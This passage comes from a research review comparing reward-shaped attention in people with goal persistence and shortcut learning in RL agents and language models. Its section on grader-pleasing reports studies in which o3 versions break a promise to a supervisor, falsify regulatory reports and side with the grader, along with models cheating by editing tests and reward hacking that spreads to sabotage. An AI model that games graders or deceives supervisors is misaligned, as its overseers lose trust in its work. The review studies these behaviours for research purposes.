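The second row shows all three effects. Diamond keeps its value, red gains more, and cross gets half the value it would have had alone. The second and third rows differ because of the order of the goals. In the last row the goals share no features, so the second stage adds new values without changing the old ones, and reversing the order would make no difference. The trained agents followed the same pattern, with clear order effects when the two goals shared a feature and no strong ones when they didn't.

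The values also predict choices. Offered a red ring and a black cross, the agent in the first row should go to each 42% of the time and to neither 16% of the time. The agent in the second row should choose the red ring 63% of the time and the black cross only 23%, although both agents finished training on the same object.

Real features differ in salience, so the researchers estimated the saliency matrix from the agents' choices. In the fitted model, the cross had a learning rate of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. If the feature values start at zero, red would account for about a third of the value of a red cross but 56% of the value of a red diamond, which matches the two agents described earlier.

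Some fitted links between features are surprising. Training on diamonds raised the estimated value of circles but barely changed that of hollow diamonds, which most people would think more similar to diamonds. The shapes were drawn with few pixels, and a network may group them in ways a person wouldn't.

### Blocking without a change in attention

The model is closely related to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which all the cues present share one prediction error. Here the error is the distance between the goal's value and the target, and the factor $P(1-P)$ changes only how quickly that error shrinks. The researchers note the resemblance and add that their model also predicts blocking and overshadowing.

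Cross ends up with 0.5 instead of 1 because red already accounts for part of the reward, as the first cue did for Kamin's rats. The blocking is only partial because red and diamond split the value of the first goal. If red alone had reached the target of 2, cross would have gained nothing.

Exploration offers another explanation. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by an AI alignment research group, an agent chooses among a few strategies with probabilities $\pi_i$. Strategy $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r$, and training strengthens the strategy in proportion to

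$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Suppose an agent uses three strategies 15%, 5% and 80% of the time, and they earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the updates for the two successful strategies are 0.12 and 0.04. They are equally good, but the first gets three times as much reinforcement because the agent tries it three times as often. The post proves that the ratio between their probabilities then keeps growing.

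An agent trained on a red diamond already heads for red things when the second stage starts, so it would get far more practice at "go to red" than at "go to crosses". That could produce inhibition even if no part of the network calculated a shared error. Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, and says that whether traits persist through reinforcement learning in language models still needs to be tested. The maze results fit both the shared-error account and the practice account, and neither requires the agent's attention to change.

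### How much the order mattered

To find out which parts of their model were doing the work, the researchers compared it with simpler versions. They measured the error of each prediction as

$$\sum_k \hat p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is how often the agent chose outcome $k$ (one object, the other or neither) and $q_k$ is the predicted probability. A perfect prediction scores 0. The table gives the average error when the researchers fitted each version to all the agents, and when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and then used it to predict those trained in two.

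| Version of the model | All agents | One stage used to predict two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| No links between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that early training affects later choices across the whole set of agents. Ignoring the order made hardly any difference when the researchers fitted the model to all the agents. The effect of order was clearer in the second test, but still much smaller than the effect of leaving out the first stage.

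One reason may be that shared features gain an advantage even when an agent trains on both goals at once. If the simplified agent in the example trained on red diamonds and red crosses together, red would end up with a value of 1.33 and each shape with 0.67. Cross would be worth less than the 1 it gets when red crosses are the only goal. So part of the apparent effect of an early goal holding back a later one comes from the overlap between the two goals. Training on the goals in order has the distinctive effect of making the first shape worth more than the second.

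The researchers accept that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation, and suggest that their model may not yet describe the effect of order properly. The model as a whole did well, using 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Scoring every object separately for every agent takes 7,152 parameters and reduces the error to 0.092. The full model achieves 79% of that reduction, measured from the error when every object is given an equal chance.

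### A lasting value or a lasting bias in attention?

In the model, only the values change during the simulated training, while the saliency matrix stays fixed and is the same for every agent. The model is therefore closer to Rescorla and Wagner's theory, in which the salience of a cue is constant, than to Mackintosh's, in which learning alters it. Value persistence superficially resembles value-driven capture, since a feature that once brought reward still influences behaviour after training has moved on. But the model's success shows that lasting value is enough to predict most of these choices, without any learned change in salience.

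The networks may still have changed how they processed the old features. An agent that processed red more strongly might make similar choices to one that valued red more, and the model doesn't have separate quantities for processing and value. When the feature values are written as $Sw$, the matrix $S$ determines only how fast they change. The model can therefore represent a feature that is easy to learn about or one that is highly valued, but not one that an agent notices more without valuing it more.

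Blocking itself could help to separate the theories. In *PALMS*, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) describe a free program that simulates several theories of learning. They simulated an experiment like Kamin's, in which cue B was added to the already trained cue A. Doubling the salience of B and its comparison cue clearly increased how much was learned about B under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but hardly increased it under an extended version of Mackintosh's theory. Fixman and colleagues suggest that A had become more salient in the first phase, which may have cancelled out B's advantage.

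The maze model predicts that a new feature will end up with the same fraction of its usual value whether it is a conspicuous cross or a dull diamond, provided that salience is fixed, features don't affect one another, and the shared feature starts the second stage with the same value. In the example, that fraction is one half. If the first stage had also doubled the salience of red, red would take two-thirds of the remaining value, and cross would finish at 0.33 instead of 0.5. Inhibition consistently stronger than the fixed-salience model allows would therefore suggest that attention had changed, although more practice at following red could have the same effect.

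Attentional capture in people also interrupts something they are trying to do. In the simplified model, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross gives both objects a value of 2. It would go to each 47% of the time when offered both, although only the red cross had earned it anything recently. Such an agent simply has two goals. Counting which object it reaches can't reveal distraction, but researchers could take the trials in which it reaches the red cross and check whether it takes a longer route when something blue is nearby.

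### Reward, exposure and chance

The comparison behind value persistence was between agents whose first goals differed in one feature. If one group had trained on blue, the comparison group had neither earned reward for blue things nor seen any. In principle, familiarity with blue could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups, much as unpaid searching for a colour may explain some of the effect in people.

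Familiarity is a less likely explanation here than in the human experiments, because without reward a maze agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular. But seeing blue objects could still help a network learn to detect them, and make it easier to attach value to them later. The experiments lack a control group of agents that see blue objects equally often in the first stage but earn reward for something unrelated. Distractors are not quite an adequate substitute, because training teaches the agent to choose the goal over them, which gives their features a lower value than exposure alone would.

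The researchers also used only one random seed for each sequence of goals, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents trained in the same way could end up with quite different preferences. The averages are still fairly reliable, because the same comparison recurs with many colours and shapes. Individual cases, such as the agent that kept its preference for blue and diamonds, are better treated as illustrations. All the agents shared the same learning method, type of network and kind of maze, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in other settings.

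### When the old goal is still there but no longer pays

The comparison with people is weakest on extinction. Without distractors, an agent that has moved on from blue diamonds to red crosses doesn't encounter another blue diamond until the test, so it has no chance to learn that blue diamonds no longer bring reward. Its situation resembles the months that people spent away from Anderson and Yantis's laboratory more than the later experiments, in which hundreds of unrewarded trials gradually reduced the bias.

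Training with distractors could provide a proper test, because the old goal can reappear as an object that earns no reward. But the averages that show persistence, strengthening and inhibition all exclude the agents trained this way.

The model does make a prediction about them. When a distractor is present, each update raises the features of the goal and lowers those of the distractor, in proportion to

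$$(1-P_g)\,S^{\top}\phi_g-P_d\,S^{\top}\phi_d ,$$

where $P_g$ and $P_d$ are the probabilities of choosing the goal and the distractor. Take the simplified agent that has learned to value blue and diamond at 1 each, and train it on red crosses until learning stops.

| Distractor in the second stage | Final value of blue | Final value of diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Blue ring | 0.30 | 1 |
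| Blue diamond | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The old values should almost disappear if the old goal remains in view, and stay unchanged if it doesn't. When the researchers fitted the model without the agents trained with distractors, it predicted those agents' choices with an error of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for assuming equal chances. This offers some indirect support, but the error covers every kind of distractor, including many that had never been a goal.

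A card-playing agent gives more direct evidence that agents stop favouring something they used to favour if they keep encountering it. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed an agent called SpireZero through real updates to *Slay the Spire 2*, a game in which players build a deck of cards while fighting monsters. SpireZero learned by PPO from its own games and kept learning after each update.

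One game update weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual. The card had always given the player energy, which is needed to play other cards, but after the update it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight that turn. Before the update, the agent took the card at three out of four opportunities. That rate then halved within about 35 million decisions and soon fell to zero. The agent kept the rest of its skill, and when Wang and colleagues returned it to the old version of the game, it played as well as an agent that had stayed on that version throughout.

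The agent still recognised the card. In fights where it held Forgotten Ritual and a card that could activate it, the agent rarely wasted the ritual by playing it too early. If the researchers made the activating move themselves, the agent often played the ritual next. But it no longer chose to add the card to its deck, which suggests that it had come to value the card less, not that it failed to notice it.

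The researchers then restored the card's original rule, but the agent never took the card in 156 opportunities. During further training, the card stayed unused for roughly 200 million decisions, and its popularity took 400 to 500 million decisions to reach half its former level. Recovery began with the few occasions when the game put a copy in the agent's hand during a fight.

A reward history can thus have the opposite effect to capture. People in the laboratory kept seeing the old colour whether or not they wanted to, so they kept getting evidence of its value. But once SpireZero stopped choosing the card, it had almost no way to learn that the card had become valuable again.

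## Language models that learn to please the grader

Unlike the maze agents and SpireZero, which could learn what earned reward only by earning it, a language model can also read about it. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it about how companies train and score models. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and an automated grader scores each attempt, perhaps by running tests on the code. The score is the reward, so signs of what the grader checks are cues with a long reward history.

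In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When pleasing the grader and following the developers' intentions earn the same reward, ordinary training can't separate them, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore taught models that the two conflicted.

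### Teaching a model what its grader prefers

Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it expects evaluators to want. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a false claim as true. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

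One new belief on its own would be ambiguous. A model that learns that graders favour single quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and something similar happened in the team's early trials. Each model therefore learned that the grader and another party had opposite preferences, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

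where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. In the first term the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second they have swapped. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Rates near 0 or 100% have little room to move, so the main comparisons replaced each rate with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$.

The team picked three choices in Python code that have no right answer: how to build a list, which quotation marks to use, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, a fictional European Union regulation. The team retrained 36 copies of each model, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices and two directions. The models were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different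 stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, with equal amounts about each party. The team then tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 300 answers per set.

### Later versions sided more with the grader

The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 sets grew during training, whichever party the grader disagreed with. The gaps between the other parties stayed small and changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less consistent on longer programming exercises.

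The stable gaps between other parties are a useful but limited control. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, that could have magnified an existing preference for the grader while leaving near-zero preferences near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with the later versions' longer reasoning, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

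They also tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than quotation marks. In one programming task, the model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish without that tool. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewarded task completion and the other rewarded honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

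| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it was trained on any of the documents, so most of the large gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general. Comparing opposite sets of documents should largely cancel that effect, but the drop under both sets shows that the retraining changed more than beliefs about the grader.

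To check the method, the team trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy.

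A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the list-building feature, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

The evidence that the tendency grows still comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Its training may have differed in some important way, or the documents may not have worked as well on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method needed a lot of adjustment and that a negative result on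 a new model would be hard to interpret.

### A learned pull, or reasoning about reward

The results have two possible explanations. Past reward may have trained the model to respond to anything connected with graders, even when that isn't useful, much as a colour that once earned people a reward still distracts them. Or the model may reason about what will earn reward, and consider the grader only because the grader's preferences help predict it.

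The coding features favour the second reading over a simple habit. Copies of the same model, with the same reward history, followed opposite preferences after learning from opposite documents, so past reward for single quotation marks cannot explain the difference. Some of the written reasoning also supports the second reading. In one example, the late version's reasoning included the preferences of both the leadership and the grader, an observation that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and a plan to break its promise. But the researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this reasoning is.

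A pull toward the grader could still operate earlier, by affecting which facts the model recalls. In another example, the late version recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double ones. If reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to recall facts about graders, it could side with the grader more often without placing more value on the grader's approval. This would be the closest parallel here to an agent noticing a cue more readily.

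None of these studies measures attention. The grader gap is a difference in behaviour, and even a high attention weight on the word "grader" would not show that the word affected the answer. Højmark and colleagues do cite evidence from inside models. Anthropic's monitors detected signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, steering the network away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but the effect could come from either a pull on attention or reasoning. These findings also mean a model may be reasoning about a grader when its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

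Several observations would help to separate the two readings:

- Researchers could compare only the answers in which a model recalled both parties' preferences. If the grader gap disappeared, easier recall would be the better explanation.
- They could teach a model that the grader still prefers single quotation marks but that nobody uses its scores any more. A model that reasons about reward should stop following the grader, whereas a learned pull should persist, as people's bias did when both fruits became equally valuable.
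- They could mention a grader whose preference has no bearing on the task. Worse performance would suggest distraction.
- They could train a second model on the same tasks and the same text about graders, but make its reward unrelated to what the graders favour. This would separate the effect of reward from that of exposure.

One example resembles the test with an irrelevant grader. In the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. It had reasoned its way to an even number, so the cue had changed what it was trying to do, even though the error looks like a person's glance at the wrong circle.

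### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained on reward will not usually come to pursue reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The agent may later learn what the button does, but knowing this gives it no reason to press the button, because reward has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

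One objection is that training selects agents that earn high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, an agent that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. This is the same argument from equal reward histories, with reward as one of the possible goals.

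Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, extends this idea to values in general. It treats an agent's values as a collection of tendencies, or shards, that past reward has strengthened and particular situations trigger. The maze agents that kept going to blue objects after their goal had changed fit this description well. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in similar terms. Turner has since become less committed to predicting which shards will form, expecting the most important systems to be language models with added tools rather than networks that are themselves agents.

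Turner's essay accepted that if an agent already acts because it expects reward, reward will strengthen that way of thinking, but it had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. A model that has read about graders can reason about them from the start, without having to discover the reward button by chance.

In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that it isn't true by definition that agents pursue reward, but later added that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheating on programming tests. But cheating alone is weak evidence of reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a boat-racing agent can exploit a flaw in its scoring without any concept of reward, while a model can decline to cheat only because it expects the grader to notice. Such a model is seeking reward even though it behaves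 as intended.

The o3 results count against any confident prediction that trained models will ignore reward, but they are compatible with Turner's account of how reward works. Training may have reinforced reasoning about graders because it led to successful answers, as it would any other tendency. The results also don't show that reward has become the model's main goal. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser must reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The quotation marks case didn't test this, because the code could work either way, and neither did the promise task, because the grader rewarded completion itself. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking directly, two versions of o3 often did what the grader favoured, but not reliably (39% to 42% of cases).

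### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A tendency can spread in training even if nobody means to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits through a population. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

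Here $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and $w$ is the relative weight that training gives each answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention a grader. These succeed 80% of the time, the others succeed 50% of the time, and an update doubles the weight of successful answers from 1 to 2. The average weight is 1.56 and the covariance is 0.048, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20% to about 23%. The equation requires only a correlation, so the mentions might have helped the answers succeed, or they might just have been more common in careful answers. In tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

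Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 updates in an environment double the odds of any successful strategy relative to a useless one. A local trick starts with odds of 1 to 10, and a general strategy of finding out what the grader wants starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the odds of both have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the same updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each needing its own trick, the odds of each trick double only once,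 to 1 to 5. The general strategy works in all ten environments, so its odds still double ten times, to about 1 to 1, making it about five times as common as any one trick.

*Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which a large enough variety of tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. The variety needed is related to the initial rarity by roughly a power law. Turner had raised the possibility in 2022, noting that tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might all reinforce thinking about reward.

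But variety in training environments should help any strategy that transfers well, including reading instructions carefully and trying to do what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally. The o3 comparison doesn't test the prediction, because the versions differed in how much training they had. A proper test would hold training compute fixed and change only the number of environments.

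If the prediction is right, a remedy that worked for game agents may not work for language models. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels broke the link between the coin and the wall. But adding more tasks to a language model's training doesn't break the link between pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour in every task.

### When cheating spreads

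Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined what happens when the grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Models that learned to cheat on some of the company's real coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as attempting sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues interpret this wider misbehaviour as a sign that the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

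Researchers can reduce the spread with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the cheating as acceptable, although models trained this way can still generalise badly. The models still cheat and earn reward for it, so what a language model learns depends on the instructions it was given during training as well as on which actions earned reward.

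## How the human and machine cases compare, and the rival explanations

Most of the machine experiments measured which goal an agent pursued, whereas the human experiments measured how much a once-rewarded colour interfered with a goal people already had. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring interference in a machine. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one version, every factual question began with a line that resembled a web-index label but had no bearing on whether the model needed to search.

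The researchers then put the label on maths problems from another collection. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the label. It still solved 83.0%, against 84.4% without the label, so the search seems to have interrupted its work without replacing it. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. A model trained without that cue scored 89.2% with or without the instruction.

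The table compares this case with the main earlier ones on the four tests. The two-stage mazes come from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another.

| Case | Depends on reward, not just exposure | Outlasts the reward | Works against the current goal | Altering the cue changes behaviour |
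|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: coloured circles (Anderson and colleagues) | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| People: costly distractors (Le Pelley, Watson and colleagues) | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| CoinRun: the coin (Langosco, Shah and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not met | Not met |
| Maze with cheese (Mini and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Met |
| Pong with two balls (Beylier and colleagues) | Met, with a confound | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
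| Pong opponent's paddle (Delfosse and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Met |
| Two-stage mazes (Brown and Young) | Not tested | Met | Not tested | Met |
| Weakened card (Wang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not met | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pleasing the grader (Højmark and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Met |
| Web-index label (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Met |

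Most of the table's entries for machines are "not tested", so it mainly shows missing comparisons, not failures. Researchers often altered the cue but rarely gave two agents the same experience with different rewards. The two-ball Pong experiment came closest to doing this, although the second ball also moved differently in the two versions. Brown and Young's agents kept valuing features of a first goal that no longer appeared in training, whereas the card-playing agent abandoned a card that it kept encountering. No machine case yet shows a bias that reward created and that persisted after the reward ended.

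The human evidence is also more mixed than its two rows suggest. In De Cesarei and colleagues' experiments, a distractor's past value made no significant difference on average. In Milner and colleagues' clearest case, the bias faded over hundreds of unrewarded trials.

### Distraction and the wrong goal

A distracted person still has the original goal. People who saw the high-value colour took only 16 ms longer to find the odd shape. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin because it is heading somewhere else. Extra time can therefore help a distracted person recover, but it didn't correct Shah and colleagues' agent, which spent its longer episodes collecting shields it no longer needed.

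Reward-shaped salience could still contribute to both. If a feature draws more processing during training, it may have more influence on what the agent learns next, and therefore on which goal the agent ends up pursuing. Something like distraction could plausibly lead to goal misgeneralisation in this way. But several other explanations account for the same wrong goal without any change in salience.

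### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 for deep networks' tendency to exploit surface regularities instead of learning the intended task (*Epistemic Regret Minimization*, 2026). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that relies on texture and might misclassify a hairless cat because its wrinkly skin resembles an elephant's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as similar, except that the shortcut is a reward function.

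The best argument for this explanation comes from image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures and never receive a reward. If they still favour one of two features that fit the training data equally well, we don't need a special theory of reward to explain why an agent favours the end of a level over a coin.

Yang and colleagues conclude from their other results that competence with a tool is a key factor in whether a model forms a shortcut to it. When they attached code-like cues, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the maths problems, the model didn't learn to run needless code on factual questions, even though the training data were just as lopsided as before. Its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on maths had stayed between 45% and 50%.

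The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with 39.2 for the web-index label. Both kinds of cue had appeared with the same questions and the same kind of reward, so reward history can't explain the difference. The model had probably learned from earlier training text that web indexes are associated with searching.

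Shortcut learning and reward-shaped salience predict different outcomes for an agent that keeps learning after the regularity breaks. A shortcut that no longer brings success should fade like any other mistake. If reward has changed the cue's salience, the agent should keep processing the cue more strongly even after it stops acting on it. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the needless searches by deducting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. However, counting searches can't show whether the model still processed the label more strongly.

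### Features that are easy to extract

To explain why a network relies on a particular shortcut, Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

Researchers generated examples with two hidden features and made one more available by amplifying its signal. When both features indicated the right class 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one than a statistically ideal classifier would. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less reliable than the other. The bias was larger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear ones. An image network also favoured the larger shape in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class.

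This fits CoinRun. The coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well, but the wall marking the end, which runs along the edge of the screen, should be easier to extract than a small coin.

Availability also depends on the network and how it learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks classified images made of two tiles. Changing the activation function, the calculation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, shifted the networks' reliance from one tile to the other. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two common methods of updating a network's weights, using the same data for both. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple, misleading feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the complex feature that gave the right answer. Two agents with identical reward histories might therefore learn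 different goals because their activation functions or update methods differ.

Availability alone can't explain preferences that change with the reward, as they did in people tested with the coloured circles and, less conclusively, in the two-ball Pong agents.

In agents that train in stages, availability and reward-shaped salience may be the same thing. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which networks typically favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read out before training began. An agent starting a second stage begins with the network produced by the first. If reward in the first stage made red easier to read out, red would be more available from then on. We could then define reward-shaped salience as availability that reward has changed, and measure it by how easily a researcher can read the feature out of the network.

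### Gradient starvation

A network may never properly learn a second useful feature once it has learned the first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of it. Each training example changes the network in proportion to the network's error on that example. When one feature is enough to get the example right, the error is small, so the network learns little more from it.

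A logistic classifier with two features shows how this works. Suppose both features always indicate the correct class. Feature $i$ has strength $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, so it contributes evidence $z_i=s_iw_i$. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=z_1+z_2$. Gradient descent on the standard logistic loss then changes the evidence at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{s_i^2}{1+e^{m}} .$$

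Because $m$ includes the evidence from both features, learning about either one slows the learning of both. If the weights start at zero, the evidence after training for a time $t$ satisfies

$$m+e^{m}=1+(s_1^2+s_2^2)\,t,\qquad z_2=\frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}\,m .$$

The table shows the results for $s_2=1$ and $t=10$. The last column gives the probability of the correct class when only feature 2 is present.

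| Feature 1 | Evidence from feature 1 | Evidence from feature 2 | Feature 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 2.18 | 90% |
| As strong as feature 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 81% |
| Three times as strong | 4.11 | 0.46 | 61% |
| As strong, but already trained to 4 | 4.15 | 0.15 | 54% |

Making feature 1 three times as strong reduces the evidence from feature 2 by about two-thirds. Giving feature 1 a head start reduces it even more, although the two features are equally strong. This is blocking with a logistic error, and it could produce the inhibition in the two-stage mazes.

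Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated starvation with handwritten digits. The colour of each digit agreed with the correct label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Penalising large outputs, which stops one feature from removing nearly all the error, raised the test score to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes.

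Recent theory supports the mechanism. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies small networks on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs match, but a third input, the shortcut, nearly always gives the answer away. It proves that the network learns the shortcut first and then gets almost all the exceptions to it wrong, even with enough examples to have learned the true rule had the shortcut been absent. When exceptions are more common, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. This complicates the account, because an old cue can persist without reward having made it salient.

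But starvation may not be the only cause of shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that in linear networks a shortcut can dominate even with a penalty like the one Pezeshki and colleagues used. They found similar behaviour in experiments with more complex networks.

Starvation should end when the old cue starts to mislead. In the example where feature 1 is three times as strong, the classifier's error is about 1% when the features agree. If feature 1 then points to the wrong class, the error rises to about 97%, so the pressure to change the weights becomes about 95 times greater.

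An agent learning from reward might correct itself much more slowly, because it has to try the right action before reward can reinforce that action. In a simple policy-gradient version of the same choice, the pressure is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing correctly. When feature 1 misleads the agent, $P$ is about 0.025, and the pressure is only a little more than twice what it was when the features agreed. An old cue could therefore control behaviour for a long time because the agent rarely tries the alternative, much as SpireZero was slow to rediscover the restored card.

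### Early experience and rigid networks

Brown and Young connect their results to two other effects of early training. Primacy bias, which Nikishin and colleagues described in deep reinforcement learning in 2022, is a tendency to overfit to early experience. Loss of plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues examined in 2024, is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Together, these effects could explain why an old goal persists and a new one forms only weakly, even if the cue for the old goal has not become more salient.

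Early training without reward can also bias later learning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on labelled images of digits, with some digits much more common than others. They then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Networks whose early training had been more uneven took longer to learn the rare digits, and fewer of their weights changed along the way. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of test images that these networks could get right at least once in several attempts, but it did not do so for networks that started from random weights.

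The team also found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changed language models' internal features very little. If this is generally true, it counts against reward-shaped salience in language models, because reward would mostly change how a model uses features it already has. But a few features, such as those that represent a grader, could still change a lot even if the average change is small.

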